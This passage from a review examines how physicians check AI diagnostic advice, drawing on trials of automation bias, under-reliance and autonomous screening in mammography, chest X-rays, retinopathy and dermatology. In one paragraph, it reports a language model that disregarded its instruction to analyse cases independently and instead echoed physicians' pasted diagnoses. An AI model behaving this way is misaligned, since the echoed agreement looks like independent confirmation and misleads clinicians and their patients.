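Physicians can check an answer against the passage it cites, but they did not reliably notice when a passage was about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. The numbers are small, however, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations, so physicians may have found support for wrong answers mainly on questions that were confusing anyway.

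Two experiments in pathology seem more reassuring. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with a machine's estimate. In only 67 of 560 assessments did they move their estimate across the important 25% threshold to agree with the machine. The change was right 29 times and wrong 38 times, so wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of assessments. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists worked both with and without a model. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 0.6% of observations, and improvements were more common.

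These percentages count every case, including the many in which the machine was right and could not mislead anyone. In the dermatology experiment, physicians gave up 17 right answers, which is 2.3% of all 736 decisions but 35% of the 48 in which wrong advice could have overturned a right answer. The lung trial is good evidence that its model helped pathologists overall. Its 0.6% does not show that they were good at catching the model's errors, because the figure would also be low if the model made few of them.

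### Rejecting correct advice

Physicians also reject correct advice. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies call this algorithmic aversion and warn of it alongside automation bias. Under-reliance is a more neutral name, since a physician can reject good advice without disliking machines. For example, the British reading panels overruled correct flags in 93 women with cancer.

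Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether a language model helps physicians diagnose. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians had an hour for up to six written cases, and half of the physicians could use a language model as well as their usual resources. Graders scored the whole line of reasoning, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who did not have it.

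Under-reliance is one explanation. Another is that the physicians did not know how to get good answers from the model, since about a third had never used such a program. Several of the same researchers tested this in a follow-up trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025). They gave 70 physicians a version of GPT-4 that made its own diagnosis and then compared its reasoning in writing with the physician's. They reused the cases and the scoring scheme. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they consulted the model after answering, and 85% when they consulted it first. The model alone scored 87%.

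Unlike the earlier study, the follow-up found that physicians benefit from a language model when the program is built to work with them, but they still did no better than the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a trial of treatment decisions by Goh's team. Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher and took longer than those without it, but they did not outperform GPT-4 by itself.

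In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) varied whether radiologists reading chest X-rays saw a machine's predictions and whether they saw the patient's history. The history improved diagnoses, but the predictions did not improve them consistently.

Researchers compared radiologists' judgements with those of an ideal reader who combines all the evidence according to the laws of probability. The radiologists gave the machine's prediction too little weight relative to their own view, and they mistakenly treated it as independent evidence. For example, a radiologist might suspect pneumonia because of a faint shadow, and the machine might give a high probability because of the same shadow. If she then becomes much more confident, she has counted the shadow twice.

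Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, it is usually best to assign a case to either a radiologist or the machine alone, rather than to a radiologist with the machine's help. This conclusion depends on how accurate the machine is and what information the radiologist and the machine each have. A radiologist who knows the patient's history may be the better choice when that history matters.

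### Measured override rates in the accuracy formula

The dermatology experiment is useful here because Chanda and colleagues published enough counts to work out both rates in the formula.

| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| CORA wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| All | 608 | 128 | 736 |

CORA alone was right in 87.5% of decisions. Physicians ended with the right answer in 33.7% of the cases in which it was wrong, and with a wrong answer in 10.4% of the cases in which it was right. (With several answers to choose from, a physician can replace one wrong answer with another, so the first rate counts only corrections.) The formula then gives:

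> change = (92/736 × 31/92) − (644/736 × 67/644) = 4.2% − 9.1% = −4.9 percentage points

The physicians were 11.8 points more accurate with CORA than without it, but 4.9 points less accurate than CORA alone. They were about three times as likely to correct a wrong answer from CORA as to change a right one to a wrong one. CORA gave seven right answers for every wrong one, so they would have needed a ratio of seven to one to match its accuracy.

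Most of the loss came from under-reliance. In 61 decisions, physicians started with a wrong answer and did not adopt CORA's right one, while in 17 they gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one. When exactly one side was right, physicians made the wrong choice about 35% of the time, whether the right answer was CORA's or their own. Under-reliance caused more errors because CORA was right in 171 of those 219 disagreements.

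A more accurate model leaves physicians fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to reject by mistake. When Chanda and colleagues ran the same system on GPT-5, it answered 93.0% of the benchmark questions correctly, or about 13 for every wrong answer. But the questions came from public examination sets and included only those for which the system rated the evidence it had found as sufficient. On open-ended questions from recent case reports, which the models could not have seen in training, the version that the physicians had used was right only 62.2% of the time. If physicians corrected wrong answers and rejected right ones at the same rates there, checking would raise accuracy by about six percentage points instead of lowering it by five. The rates would probably change, since physicians would find those cases harder too. Still, the example shows how much the value of checking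 depends on the cases a system is used for.

### Why physicians follow wrong outputs

Automation bias is partly a matter of attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises Parasuraman and Manzey's review of automation in aviation, medicine and the military. They distinguished complacency, in which people come to rely on a system, from bias, in which they adopt its advice without verifying it independently, and they explained both by how people divide limited attention. A radiologist with a long list of images has limited attention for each one, and she will rarely find an error by checking a system that is nearly always right.

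This would also explain why physicians might become less vigilant when errors are rare, as AHRQ warns. The experiments hardly test that explanation because they include so many errors. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases in the mammography experiment and in half of the altered set in the ChatGPT trial. In the British mammography test, by contrast, only one in 118 women the system cleared had cancer.

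*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more often when its output is harder to corroborate, and that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often than others do. If so, physicians are most likely to accept an output without question when the machine's opacity leaves them least able to verify it.

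Some of this deference may have little to do with machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made physicians' diagnoses worse with or without that label, so replacing the machine with a fallible colleague would not remove the problem.

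Physicians can under-rely on a machine's diagnosis because they know their own reasons but usually not the machine's, and so naturally give their own view more weight. Past experience may also contribute. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a senior radiologist told the researchers that many colleagues had had bad experiences with older detection software and might distrust newer tools.

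### Who should answer first

When a physician sees the machine's answer before forming her own, she may start from it and adjust too little, which is called anchoring. The obvious remedy is to have her give her own answer first. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this remedy on 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the machine's predictions from the start. The other eight had to enter a provisional diagnosis before seeing the predictions, and could then revise it.

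The design allowed a clean measurement of anchoring. The machine gave each finding a confidence score, and the screen showed a red triangle if the score was 60% or more. Findings that scored just under and just over 60% should be about equally likely to be real, so a large gap in how often radiologists reported them would suggest that the triangle had influenced them. Radiologists who saw the predictions from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the line and 48% of those just above it. For those who answered before seeing the predictions, the figures were 25% and 40%. The triangle influenced both groups, but it had more influence on those who saw it from the start.

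Answering before they saw the predictions made radiologists less likely to agree with the machine, whether it was right or wrong. On findings that experts seldom dispute, those who answered first were right 66% of the time when the machine was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw the predictions at once. When the machine was right, the figures were 94% for those who answered first and 96% for the others. These differences could be due to chance. If they are real, answering first reduces overall accuracy when the machine is usually right. This machine was right on 94% of all findings, so in 100 findings, answering first would lead to about a quarter of one more correct diagnosis when the machine was wrong and nearly two fewer when it was right.

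The radiologists who answered first also hardly ever changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 judgements, and only about 5% of those that differed from the machine's. In the dermatology experiment, physicians who also answered first switched to CORA's answer in 127 of the 219 disagreements in which either they or CORA was right. The veterinary radiologists saw only a percentage and a triangle, and nearly half of the machine's positive flags were false, so they had less reason to adopt its answers. Answering first did not take them noticeably longer, as both groups averaged about three minutes per image.

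Everett and colleagues compared physicians who consulted a language model before making their own diagnosis with physicians who consulted it afterwards. Overall scores did not differ significantly, but physicians who consulted the model first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient. After consulting the model, the second group improved on these parts in 52 cases and got worse in 12.

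The trial also found that the model anchored on physicians' answers. When physicians pasted in their own answer with the case, the model's list included all three of their diagnoses in 48% of a small sample of cases. When they pasted in only the case, the model's list overlapped completely with other physicians' lists in 3%. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's view, but it evidently did not. A physician who takes this agreement as confirmation is relying partly on her own opinion. Hospitals could avoid the problem by running the model on the case before it receives her answer.

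### Explanations, confidence displays and training

The heat maps in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment did little to help physicians who had received wrong predictions. Written reasoning may work better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave each radiologist 20 published cases with images. One group worked without help. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no help. The other two formats made no significant difference.

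Spitzer and colleagues think that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five.

| Format | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

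The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation, but they accepted right ones more often, so the reasoning seems to have reduced under-reliance more than automation bias. Part of the benefit may also come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it did not. When the researchers looked only at cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the benefit was no longer significant. The model alone again did better than every group of radiologists.

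Radiologists deferred most when they saw the list of five diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so radiologists choose from it and stop thinking of other possibilities. This is awkward for hospitals, because physicians are supposed to list several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early.

Confidence displays have more direct support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. Three language models from different families supplied the rating. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a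 margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

The trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show which one helped. The light, like the AQuA program for virtual staining, is a second machine check that the physician has to trust. Errors that researchers insert into one model's answer are probably easy for three other models to detect, but errors that all the models share because they learned from similar text would get a green light.

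Training alone has not protected physicians from wrong advice. All the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had learned to evaluate a model's output critically, but wrong advice still lowered their scores by 14 points. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the effect might have been larger without the training.

Another approach is to make people request the machine's advice or wait for it to load. Fogliato and colleagues review experiments in which this improved people's decisions and reduced their reliance on the machine, but it took more time, and most participants were not experts.

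### Conditions that a laboratory cannot reproduce

A physician's mistake in an experiment harms no patient and brings no lawsuit, and it is hard to predict how this affects the results. A physician with a real patient may check more carefully, or she may follow the machine because she expects a jury would blame her for ignoring it. The veterinary experiment is weak evidence for more careful checking. Seeing the machine's predictions from the start made radiologists 11 points more likely to report a flagged finding if it was not critical to the animal's health, but only 2 points more likely if it was.

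Disease is also far more common in experiments than in a screening clinic, because a study with one cancer in 100 images would need thousands of readings to measure anything. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they call an image suspicious when cancers become more common. Their error rates in an experiment may therefore differ from those in the clinic even if they try equally hard. The same shift could occur in practice if a hospital uses a system to remove the clearly normal images, leaving radiologists with a higher proportion of cancers.

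Most trials of language models use finished written cases. These cases already contain the relevant symptoms and test results, so these trials cannot test whether a wrong suggestion would have led the physician to ask the wrong questions. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a program instead made suggestions while physicians were still questioning a simulated patient. Written cases also do not reproduce the time pressure of a busy day. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts under time pressure did not give up correct judgements more often, but when they did give them up, their estimates were further from the truth.

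Participants also used the machine only briefly, for 75 minutes in the ChatGPT trial and about two hours in the veterinary experiment. Six cases are too few for a physician to learn which outputs to distrust, especially when nobody tells her afterwards which ones were wrong. Over months she might learn this, but she might also stop looking closely or lose some of the skill that checking requires.

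## Trials and clinics where fewer diagnoses are checked

American radiologists had spent years checking a machine's output on real patients before deep learning arrived. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which the FDA first approved for mammography in 1998, marked spots on an image that might be cancer. The radiologist first read the mammogram on her own, then switched on the marks and looked again at each marked spot before she decided. CAD did not replace any human reading and was meant to catch cancers she had overlooked.

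*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) compared results at 43 American facilities, seven of which introduced computer-aided detection during the study. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that increase could be due to chance. A before-and-after comparison can mislead if something else changes at the same time, and these radiologists were still fairly new to the software.

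*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman and colleagues, 2015) analysed more data, about 626,000 mammograms read by 271 radiologists during a period when CAD was routine. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was almost identical. Among radiologists who read some images with CAD and some without, sensitivity was lower with CAD. The study did not assign images at random, so CAD may not have caused the drop, but a large benefit would probably have shown up in the results.

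Because cancer is so rare among screened women, nearly all of CAD's marks were false. A radiologist who has dismissed hundreds of false marks will find it hard to take the next one seriously. CAD's record therefore shows that a physician's review doesn't guarantee a useful system, but it doesn't settle whether newer, more accurate systems can safely replace some of the reading.

### One radiologist instead of two

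European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram, so they can remove one reading and still have a physician look at every image. The Swedish MASAI trial removed one reading for most women in one of its two groups (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Transpara software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. If the software failed to score a mammogram, two radiologists read it as usual.

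The radiologists could see the score while they read. For images that scored 8 or more, they could also switch on marks around suspicious areas, but only at the end of their own reading. For the highest-risk 1% of images, they had instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the scores, hoping they would dismiss doubtful findings more readily in low-risk images and less readily in high-risk ones. The laboratory experiments had mostly treated such influence as a danger. The radiologists did not simply follow the scores, since they recalled only 38.9% of the women in the top 1%.

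*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes other precautions. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. The researchers also planned a safety check after the first 80,000 women and set 3 cancers per 1,000 as the lowest detection rate they would accept. The rate with Transpara was 6.1 per 1,000.

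The table gives the results for the whole trial. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is the source of the data on interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result.

| | With Transpara | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
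| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. It is less certain whether they also missed fewer. Gommers and colleagues estimated the ratio between the two interval cancer rates at 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as the trial required. Lund University's announcement reports 12% fewer interval cancers but doesn't mention that the difference could be due to chance.

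Although screening found 76 extra cancers, there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Radiologists would presumably have found many of these at a later round. Finding them early is valuable if they were dangerous, but some might never have harmed the woman. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the mildest cancers still confined to the milk ducts, which is reassuring. Among invasive cancers, however, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100.

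Because MASAI assigned women at random, differences between the women are unlikely to explain its results. But radiologists both lost a colleague's second reading and gained the system's scores and marks, so the trial cannot separate the harm of the first change from the benefit of the second. It also used only one make of mammography machine, and 16 mostly experienced radiologists at a single unit read all the images. Many Swedish regions have started to introduce the method, according to Lund University.

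Kristina Lång, who led the trial, does not want to remove the remaining radiologist. She said that a radiologist must make the final diagnosis in every case, because a cancer missed by an automated system would badly damage patients' trust, according to Medical Brief's *Will AI replace radiologists, or make them even better?*

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, used the system as one of the two readers. Radiologists and the system read the same mammograms from 55,581 women, so the researchers could compare different pairs of readers. One radiologist with the system found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled about 4% fewer women. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports that the system alone performed about as well as two radiologists.

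A hospital that replaces a reader with a machine-learning system also needs a plan for images the system doesn't read. In *GEMINI*, a study at a screening service in Aberdeen, an old coding error kept the images of 4,992 women, 29% of participants, from being sent for analysis. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that the system's exclusion rules ruled out another 1,260 examinations. These women still had their usual human reading. If the service had already given up half of its readers, it would have had to find radiologists for many mammograms at short notice.

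### Quicker reading of images tagged normal

The German PRAIM study kept both radiologists but let them spend less time on examinations that AI had tagged as normal. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. A system called Vara tagged 56.7% of the examinations as normal, and radiologists who used its viewer could see the tag in their worklist. They spent an average of 39 seconds on a tagged examination and 67 seconds on one without the tag.

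Vara also had a safety net for the 1.5% of examinations it rated as most suspicious. The radiologist first read the images without help. If she called them clear, an alert showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Answering first therefore doesn't have to make people stubborn, although the veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing a machine's predictions almost never changed their minds. Vara's alerts may have been more persuasive because they were rare and pointed to a particular place.

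After statistical adjustment, radiologists using Vara found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, and those without it found 5.7. Recall rates were similar.

The normal tags are more useful for judging what universal checking achieves. In the group where at least one radiologist used Vara, the system tagged 154,891 examinations as normal. Radiologists read them all, recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers. That is about one cancer per 7,700 women and 95 recalls, a yield almost as low as in the rule-out arithmetic. At 39 seconds per examination, reading them all once would take about 1,700 hours, or 84 hours per cancer found.

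Eisemann and colleagues also report that radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that Vara had tagged in the background when neither reader could see the tags, or one in about 4,300. The lower yield with visible tags may be partly chance, since there were only 45 cancers in total. The tags could also have made radiologists less careful, but radiologists who saw them recalled a slightly larger share of the tagged women, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

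The researchers then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than with standard reading, compared with 17.6% when radiologists read everything. The recall rate would have been 15% lower. On these figures, reading the tagged examinations, which made up more than half of all mammograms, added few detections and mainly produced false alarms.

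But the calculation counts only the missed cancers that radiologists caught. Cancers that both Vara and the radiologists missed would be found later, and the study followed some women for only 200 days. PRAIM also did not assign women to the two groups at random. Some radiologists read the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to other software for the difficult ones. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group. Before the correction, the group with Vara had more recalls per 1,000 women than the other group (44.5 versus 38.4), but afterward it had slightly fewer (37.4 versus 38.3). Other researchers should repeat the study, because the result depends so much on the statistical method and employees of Vara were among the researchers.

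### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

Some years earlier, researchers had proposed leaving low-risk mammograms unread. AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* describes an analysis of old images in which the 60% with the lowest AI scores could have gone unread without missing any cancer that screening had found. The researchers suggested using the time saved on women whom radiologists had cleared despite high scores. The top 5% of scores included 53 of 200 later interval cancers.

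A Spanish trial tested a similar approach on new patients. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that 31,301 women took part between 2022 and 2024. Transpara cleared the low-risk images alone, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. This reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. Across the whole trial, that is about 30 more cancers and 220 more recalls.

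Every woman in the trial also had standard double reading, in parallel with the new method, according to an abstract published by France's Institut national du cancer. Each woman therefore serves as her own comparison, and radiologists can find cancers the system cleared. But as in PRAIM, this design does not reveal cancers that both methods miss. All the extra cancers came from ordinary mammography. With tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast, detection and recalls stayed about the same.

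When researchers choose what share of mammograms will go unread, they don't always base it on how many missed cancers they are willing to accept. One simulation listed in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of ways to combine readers and machines, used a cut-off chosen in advance so that about half of the examinations would need no human reading. A hospital with too few radiologists will be tempted to choose its cut-off the same way.

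Regulators now allow less checking by radiologists than the trials did. In September 2026, Vara received European certification to report normal screening mammograms in 32 countries without direct review by a radiologist, according to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026). Certification allows a company to sell a product for that use, but a screening programme still has to adopt it. The German programme in PRAIM followed a binding national guideline that required two radiologists to read every examination.

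### Diabetic eye disease

The longest experience with autonomous diagnosis comes from outside radiology. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, often without symptoms until sight is at risk, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first system that could diagnose this damage without a physician interpreting the result. Staff at a family doctor's practice photograph both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

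*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten practices. The staff who photographed their eyes had no previous experience and received four hours of training. For comparison, specialists at a separate centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes.

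Of the 819 participants with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease. The system missed 25 of them, or about one in eight, and wrongly referred 65 of the other 621. The researchers had set minimum values for sensitivity and specificity in advance, and the system exceeded both. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system, but the fixed targets and outside graders made it hard to choose a favorable analysis afterwards.

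Missing one case in eight is less alarming here than it would be in an emergency, because this disease usually develops slowly and the patient is due for another test a year later. The system is not meant for people who are pregnant, because the disease can progress quickly during pregnancy, or for people who already have symptoms such as blurred vision. It also rejects poor photographs. The operator can try again, and a patient without a usable image goes to a specialist.

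How often the system rejects images depends on where it is used. In the American trial, it could analyse images from about 96% of patients. *Validation of automated screening for referable diabetic retinopathy* (van der Heijden and colleagues, 2018) tested it on photographs from a Dutch diabetes service, where only 898 of 1,415 people had images of sufficient quality. The system caught 91% of cases by one grading standard, under which only 22 people had the disease, and 68% by another. The American operators could retake a blurred photograph on the spot, which probably explains part of the difference in image quality.

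For many patients, the alternative to the machine is no examination. Wolf and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an autonomous AI examination at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the first group had been examined, but only 22% of the second group had. The trial is good evidence that an immediate test reaches more patients, but weaker evidence for leaving out the physician, because a clinic could also photograph the retina on the spot and send the image to a specialist.

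IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, remains on the American market, and the FDA has since authorised competing systems for the same task. Trials have shown that IDx-DR detects disease and that more people get tested when it is used. It would take much longer to establish whether fewer of them go blind.

### Normal chest X-rays

European regulators certified ChestLink, a system made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, in 2022 to write final reports without a radiologist for chest X-rays that show no abnormality. If the system's confidence that an image is normal is too low, a radiologist handles the case. Oxipit recommends that a hospital first run the system on its old images and then under supervision before letting it report alone.

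Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested ChestLink on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. Specialist chest radiologists, working separately from those who had written the original reports, decided which X-rays were abnormal. ChestLink flagged 99.1% of the abnormal ones, according to Medical Brief's *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input*, while the radiologists' original reports had identified only about 72%.

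Because of this caution, ChestLink correctly cleared only 120 of the 429 normal images, which could have saved radiologists about 8% of their reports. It also cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal images, so about one in 13 of the patients it cleared had an abnormality, even though its sensitivity was above 99%. Overall, 72% of the patients had an abnormal X-ray, which left few normal images to clear. Normal X-rays would be much more common among a family doctor's patients.

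*Beyond autonomy* (2026) cites the same Danish study but says that ChestLink has a sensitivity of 99.9% and reports 36.4% of normal images, both better than the figures Plesner and colleagues published. The article is otherwise sceptical of autonomous medicine and argues for AI that works alongside physicians, but it accepts that autonomy suits simple, low-risk, high-volume tasks such as this one.

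A second Danish study, published in 2024, found that another commercial system could clear roughly a quarter to a half of the unremarkable X-rays while still flagging at least 98% of the others. When researchers set the system to miss as many abnormalities as the radiologists' reports did, its mistakes were on average more serious than theirs. Radiologists may leave out a finding because they already know about it or judge it unimportant for that patient, but a system given only the image cannot make that judgement.

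Both Danish studies used old images, so no patient went without a radiologist's reading because of them. They can show which abnormalities a system would have missed, but not what would have happened to the patients afterwards.

### Skin lesions in Britain

British general practitioners send large numbers of patients to hospital with a mole or other lesion that might be skin cancer, and most of these lesions are harmless. DERM, made by Skin Analytics, assesses lesions from photographs that trained staff take through a magnifying lens on a smartphone. If DERM classifies a lesion as benign, the hospital can discharge the patient or move them out of the urgent queue without a dermatologist seeing the image. Patients with suspicious results or lesions that DERM cannot assess still go to a dermatologist.

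In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the English health service on treatments and technology, recommended using DERM for three years while hospitals collect more evidence. NICE judged that DERM could roughly halve the number of urgent referrals that reach a dermatologist. An assessment prepared for NICE put DERM's sensitivity for skin cancer at about 96% and its specificity at about 65%, which means it misses around one cancer in 25 and sends on about a third of patients with harmless lesions.

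Much of this evidence comes from hospitals that already use DERM, often with the company's involvement. An advantage of these data is that they come from ordinary patients. But dermatologists rarely biopsy a lesion that looks harmless, so for many cleared patients DERM's result is compared only with an expert's opinion, and a cancer missed by both would count as a correct result. NICE also wanted more evidence on people with black or brown skin, who are poorly represented in the existing studies. Before allowing DERM to discharge patients alone, some hospitals had a dermatologist look at every lesion it would have cleared. This is a useful way to introduce a system, provided that the hospital also records which cleared patients later develop cancer.

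### The radiologists' objection

In 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America asked the FDA not to create a route to approval for autonomous systems in radiology. Ridley summarises their letter in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*. Their request covered systems that clear normal images as well as those that rule out particular diseases. The societies said that hospitals' scanners and methods differ too much, that there was no reliable way to monitor a system's performance over time, and that an autonomous system must be as safe as the physician it replaces, which they believed was "a long way off".

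Experience has supported the worry that a system may perform differently in different hospitals. Kelly and colleagues had to change the threshold of Google's system after two weeks in London, and they concluded that such systems need continuous monitoring. A software update can also change a system's performance. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of Transpara on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one, but both gave that score to about 45% of the interval cancers. The update improved the results for cancers that radiologists were already finding, but not for the ones they missed. PRAIM's software went through ten updates during the study.

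The claim about safety looks weaker now, at least for narrow tasks. ChestLink missed far fewer abnormalities than the radiologists' reports in the Danish test, and radiologists would have missed only a few of the cancers they found if they had skipped the mammograms Vara classed as normal. Human readers also don't provide the uniform standard that the letter might suggest. Chad McClennan, head of the ultrasound software company Koios Medical, told Medpage Today that physicians who viewed the same breast scans disagreed more than 30% of the time on whether to do a biopsy, though that figure comes from his own company's research.

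The societies also wanted autonomous systems to use the patient's context and detect secondary findings, as a radiologist would. The Danish result on serious errors gives this demand some support. A mammography system that checks only for cancer can miss fewer things than a system that clears chest X-rays, where the patient may have any of dozens of diseases. The case for autonomy in one task therefore doesn't automatically apply to the other.

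The letter welcomed one kind of autonomous system, which would look for signs of emphysema, fatty liver or osteoporosis in scans taken for other reasons and send its findings to the patient's doctors. Radiologists often notice these conditions, but the findings tend to get lost in their reports. If such a system misses a case, the patient is usually no worse off than before, although false alarms would still waste time and money.

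In the United States, radiologists still review the output. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the FDA cleared a modern form of CAD, software that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. In June, Aidoc (2026) announced that the FDA had given special development status to its program for drafting chest X-ray reports, but a clinician must approve each draft. Such a review may be brief. McClennan advised doctors who examine thyroid scans, most of which show nothing dangerous, to let the machine look and then "sign the report and be done with it". That would save time, but the signature would not show that anyone had verified the diagnosis.

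### What happens to the physician's skill

If a system takes over some of the reading, physicians must still handle the difficult cases and step in when it fails. They may become worse at this if they rely on the system every day. The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* identifies colonoscopy and breast screening as the areas where randomised trials give the strongest evidence that AI helps find abnormalities. Those trials measure performance while the software is running.

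*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors performed without AI after they had started using it. Four Polish centres introduced the software at the end of 2021 and then used it for some colonoscopies but not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

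A fall of six percentage points is large, and the margin of error ran from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Doctors may have lost skill, perhaps because they had got used to waiting for the software to highlight a growth. But this was another before-and-after study, with different patients in each period. The centres may also have used the software more often for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, which would leave fewer adenomas to find in the unaided group. When doctors used the software, they found adenomas in about 25% of colonoscopies, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided a few months earlier. That suggests that something besides skill had changed, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload.

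Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software for longer and then have all of them examine similar patients unaided.

MASAI offers a small indirect check. Its radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read with or without Transpara. Subtracting the results for the first 80,000 women from the final results gives the results for the later part of the trial. Without Transpara, the radiologists found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the first part and 4.6 in the later part, a difference well within what chance could produce. With Transpara, the rate rose from 6.1 to 7.2, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to use it better.

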